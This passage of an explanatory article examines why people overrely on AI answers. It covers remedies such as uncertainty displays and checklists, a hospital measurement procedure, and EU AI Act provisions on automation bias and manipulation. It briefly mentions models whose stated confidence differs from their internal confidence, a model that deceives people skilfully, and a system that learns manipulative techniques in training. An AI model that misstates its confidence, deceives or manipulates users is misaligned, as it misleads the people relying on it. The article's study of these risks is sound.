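Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But models don't reliably match the two unaided. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that models' stated confidence often differs from their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Matched wording also can't help when a model has high internal confidence in a wrong answer, because the text will sound confident too.

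A system can also show its uncertainty visually. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers, half of which were wrong, but some people also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words the model was unsure of.

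Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the rest of the text then looked certain. The other two formats for showing confidence didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer internet searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead of checking. No format reliably improved accuracy. The quality of the scores may partly explain this, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the flaws of current methods, which often give wrong answers high confidence scores.

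### Exposing inconsistencies

A system could answer the same question several times and show the user where its answers conflict. Recchia and colleagues found signs that this could help. In their first study, they read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

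Pointing out conflicts to people may work less well than letting them find conflicts themselves. The uncertainty explanations in the fact-checking experiment listed where the claim and the evidence agreed or conflicted, but they didn't significantly reduce the use of wrong verdicts. One participant found some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

Looking for contradictions also can't expose an error that the model makes consistently. If a system calls every lopsided mole a melanoma, asking it five times will produce the same diagnosis and reason. Recchia and colleagues warn that this remedy would probably fail against such a model, or against one that deceives people skilfully.

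### Giving readers points to check

A list of questions could direct readers to the premises they would otherwise accept without checking. For example, if an AI classifies a mole as suspicious because it is lopsided, the most useful question would be how many harmless moles are also lopsided.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested lists of points to check, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same subjects as before but with surgery as the medical topic. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which they knew to be right most of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included looking up the exact meaning of two verbs.

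The lists didn't help. People with them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had revised instructions and earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

The lists also seem to have made people slightly worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Both groups moved equally far towards the wrong answers, but the group with lists moved less towards the right ones.

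Part of the problem was the quality of the lists. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to usefully guide a non-expert's research. The same model wrote the lists and the answers, so it may have been unable to identify its own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that text must include relevant outside information to help people recognise errors.

Trust in the AI's answers may also have mattered. In both groups, participants became more confident in those answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirms three true statements in an explanation may become surer of its false conclusion. Ten other people, who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, also got 73% right, and two of them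 scored higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers.

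## Choosing a remedy when several causes are at work, and checking that it worked

No remedy for overreliance has worked in every setting, so a hospital that wants its staff to reject more of an AI's mistakes can't just copy the one that did best in another experiment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The hospital has to measure the causes among its own staff, choose a remedy and then measure again.

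### The procedure

1. Collect cases whose right answers the hospital already knows, including some that the AI gets wrong. Run the three-group comparison (no AI, bare answer, answer with explanation) to find the bare-answer share and the text share.
2. Choose a remedy for the larger share, unless a remedy for the smaller one is much stronger or costs fewer right answers.
3. Give the remedy to a random half of the people who see bare answers and a random half of those who see explanations. If it reduces deference, acceptance of wrong answers should fall in both groups. If it only weakens the text's influence, acceptance should fall only among people who see explanations.
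4. Measure again on new cases after a few weeks, in case people have got used to the remedy, and whenever the developer changes the model.

### A comparison per 1,000 wrong answers

The following illustrative calculation applies each of the two measured splits to 1,000 wrong AI answers that come with text, and assumes that a remedy halves one part of the AI's influence. The conversation setting comes from Jones and colleagues' third experiment, after subtracting the students who would have switched by chance. The mole setting uses the accuracy that laypeople lost when the AI was wrong.

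| Per 1,000 wrong answers | Conversation | Moles |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI caused | 392 | 211 |
| Part due to the bare answer | 142 | 146 |
| Part due to the text | 250 | 65 |
| Errors prevented by halving the bare-answer part | 71 | 73 |
| Errors prevented by halving the text part | 125 | 33 |

A remedy that targets the text clearly works better in the conversation setting, while one that targets deference clearly works better for the moles. A company that tested its remedies on one task and used the one that worked best there on the other task would choose the wrong remedy.

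The ranking of the two remedies is a little more certain than the error counts. If the text share in the conversation setting were 50%, the bottom of its plausible range, each remedy would prevent 98 errors. In the mole study, the text could add as many as 137 errors per 1,000. Halving that would prevent 69 errors, still slightly fewer than the 73 prevented by halving the errors due to the bare answer.

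### What the comparison assumes

The most important assumption is that the remedies act independently, so reducing deference leaves the text's effect unchanged. Jones and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, because a bad track record reduced the effect of conversations much more than that of hints. After a conversation, the bad record prevented 460 errors per 1,000 students who learned the correct answers. Judging by the hint groups, only 190 of these came from the bare-answer part and the other 270 from the text part. A bad record has a much stronger effect than a warning, but a remedy that lowers trust may well prevent more errors than the table shows.

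A remedy that removes people's trust in the AI may also prevent fewer wrong acceptances, because people for whom the argument alone was enough will still have that reason to accept the answer.

The calculation also assumes that both remedies are equally strong, and halving either part is ambitious. Skitka's training about errors cut the number of wrong directives that students followed by about a third. If a remedy for deference removed a third of the bare-answer part in the mole setting, it would prevent 49 errors. Deleting the explanation would prevent more, because it would remove all 65 errors that the explanation adds, even though they are the smaller share.

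But deleting the explanation would also lead people to reject some right answers, which the table doesn't count. The AI in the mole study was right about ten photos in every 12. Over 12,000 judgements, deleting the text would prevent about 130 errors on the AI's 2,000 wrong verdicts and cause about 480 on its 10,000 right ones. A hospital might still delete it if the prevented errors were much more serious than the added ones, for example if most were missed melanomas. The hospital should decide how much each kind of error matters before it sees the results.

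### Checking that people judge better

A remedy can make people accept fewer AI answers without improving their judgement. In the invented example below, an AI is right about 800 of 1,000 moles. A hospital tries two remedies separately. One is a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, and the other is a set of photos showing how lopsided harmless moles can be.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Discernment | Moles judged correctly |
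|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85% | 55% | 79% | 30 points | 770 |
| General warning | 70% | 40% | 64% | 30 points | 680 |
| Photos of harmless moles | 85% | 35% | 75% | 50 points | 810 |

The warning leads people to reject 30 more wrong answers, but also 120 more right ones. Because it reduces overall acceptance the most, it would look like the stronger remedy if we counted only how often people agree with the AI.

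Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions had a similar result. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities as well as its answer corrected 35.0% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. But they also agreed with fewer of its right answers (55.0% compared with 62.5%), and their accuracy was slightly lower (47.0% compared with 48.5%). With only 20 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance, but reporting only the corrected errors would have made the probabilities seem to help.

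A remedy's effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The general warning in the table lowers accuracy by 9 points because the AI is usually right. On a test set where the AI is wrong 70% of the time, the same warning would raise accuracy by 6 points. This is why unhelpful explanations seemed to improve people's judgement in Palod and colleagues' exam study. Most of the answers that came with them were wrong, so general distrust was enough to produce the improvement. Researchers often include extra errors to measure wrong-advice acceptance precisely. They should then recalculate accuracy using the AI's real error rate.

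Another mistake is to treat a significant change in one acceptance rate as a change in discernment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from AI that combines several kinds of input, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding from this that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the two effects don't differ reliably from each other. In log-odds, explanations increased following by 0.233 for right advice and 0.092 for wrong advice, a difference of 0.141 with a standard error of about 0.17 if the two estimates are independent.

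Small effects also require large tests. If each person judges one wrong answer and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, it would need about 230 people in each group to detect the 12.5-point drop from halving the text part in the conversation setting. The drop in the mole setting is only 3.3 points, so detecting it would take about 3,600 people in each group.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

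The second measurement can also show that the hospital misjudged the cause.

| What happens after the remedy | Likely reason | What to try instead |
|---|---|---|
| A warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike | People became more cautious but can't tell where the AI errs | Supply the missing knowledge or an independent check |
| Better explanations change nothing, and people accept wrong bare answers just as often | They were deferring to the system | Training about the system's errors, or answering before seeing the AI's answer |
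| Acceptance falls for wrong bare answers but not for explained ones | The argument convinces people who no longer trust the system | The case against the answer, or evidence that the system didn't select |
| People spend longer checking but accept as many wrong answers | Their checks confirm the error | Evidence that could contradict the answer |
| People without AI make the same mistake just as often | The AI isn't causing it | Teaching the subject, or a more accurate AI |

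The effect of a warning is easy to misread. If staff could check the AI's answers but were skipping the check, a warning should lead them to check and to reject mainly wrong answers. If acceptance of right answers falls just as much as acceptance of wrong ones, staff probably had no useful way to check, and a sterner warning would make things worse.

Asking people whether they trust the AI isn't enough to diagnose the cause or test the remedy. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students followed an always-wrong assistant about as often as an always-right one, yet they rated the always-wrong one as mistaken more often (4.0 against 3.0). Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been somewhat aware that the assistant was unreliable, but not enough to change what they did.

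### Two provisions of the EU AI Act

The cause of a mistake can also matter in law. The European Union's AI Act deals with automation bias in Article 14 and manipulation in Article 5, with very different consequences.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, to interpret the output correctly, and to override it. A provider that offers explanations to help people interpret the output might also increase the over-reliance it has to make them aware of.

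Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that its duty concerning awareness of automation bias falls explicitly only on providers, the companies that develop the systems. But deployers, the organisations that use the systems, control many of the causes, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that this includes awareness of automation bias.

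They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the duty should require measures that make automation bias less likely. But they warn that providers may then encourage overseers to reject too much, since the Act names over-reliance but not under-reliance. Measuring discernment would reveal that overcorrection.

Article 5 bans certain practices outright, for any AI system and for both providers and deployers. One is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

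The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they succeed in training on human feedback. The ban can therefore cover influence that O'Keefe's definition of persuasion excludes because it is unintended. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures.

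### An honest but mistaken explanation

Suppose the mole system misclassifies a mole and explains the wrong label, though nobody designed or trained it to mislead. If the system is high-risk and a nurse is assigned to oversee it, Article 14 applies. The duty concerns reliance on the output, so it applies whether the nurse trusted the system or found the explanation convincing. The article probably doesn't protect the woman who uses an app at home, because no organisation has assigned her to oversee it.

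Article 5 probably doesn't apply to the explanation. The European Commission doesn't normally treat false information that a generative system presents incidentally as a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. But this position covers systems that are neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as health, so the maker of a mole app can't fully rely on it.

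The ban's other conditions would still have to hold. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment, which is hardly significant harm, but a fluent explanation of why a real melanoma is harmless could delay treatment and lead to the patient's death. Even then, a regulator would need to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, not just an ordinary error.

The explanation doesn't fit neatly into the guidelines' category of lawful persuasion either, because lawful persuasion involves giving people relevant and accurate information. An honest mistake can therefore fall between the two categories. The guidelines, which aren't binding, leave such cases to individual assessment.

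### What applies in December 2026

Of the two provisions, only the ban currently applies. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26, partly because technical standards were late. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would probably include a mole app sold as a medical device. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

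The same law added bans to Article 5 that took effect on 2 December 2026. As the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains, they cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they don't change the rules on persuasion.

### Does the label matter?

One could object that a hospital doesn't need to distinguish automation bias from persuasion. It could try several remedies, compare discernment under each, and keep the best one. A missed melanoma does the same harm whether the nurse trusted the machine or believed its argument. Article 14 covers over-reliance from either cause, and regulators applying Article 5 don't have to decide which psychological theory is right.

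The hospital still benefits from knowing how much each cause contributes, even though the objection is correct about the words. Trying every remedy would take a lot of people, since a single comparison can require thousands. If the two parts are roughly independent, the split shows in advance that rewording the mole explanations could prevent at most about 65 of the 211 errors. It also suggests what to try next if a remedy fails.

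The distinction can determine whether a company may legally sell the system. A provider can respond to over-reliance with training material and a better interface. But if the text distorts decisions through a manipulative technique and is likely to cause significant harm, the system is illegal even with a notice about automation bias.

The three-group comparison could help settle such a case. The Commission requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and comparing people who saw the text with people who saw only the answer tests part of that link directly. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias and that re-enacting decisions is probably too expensive, so they expect courts to rely on expert testimony. An organisation that had measured both shares before anything went wrong could give those experts data from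 its own users.
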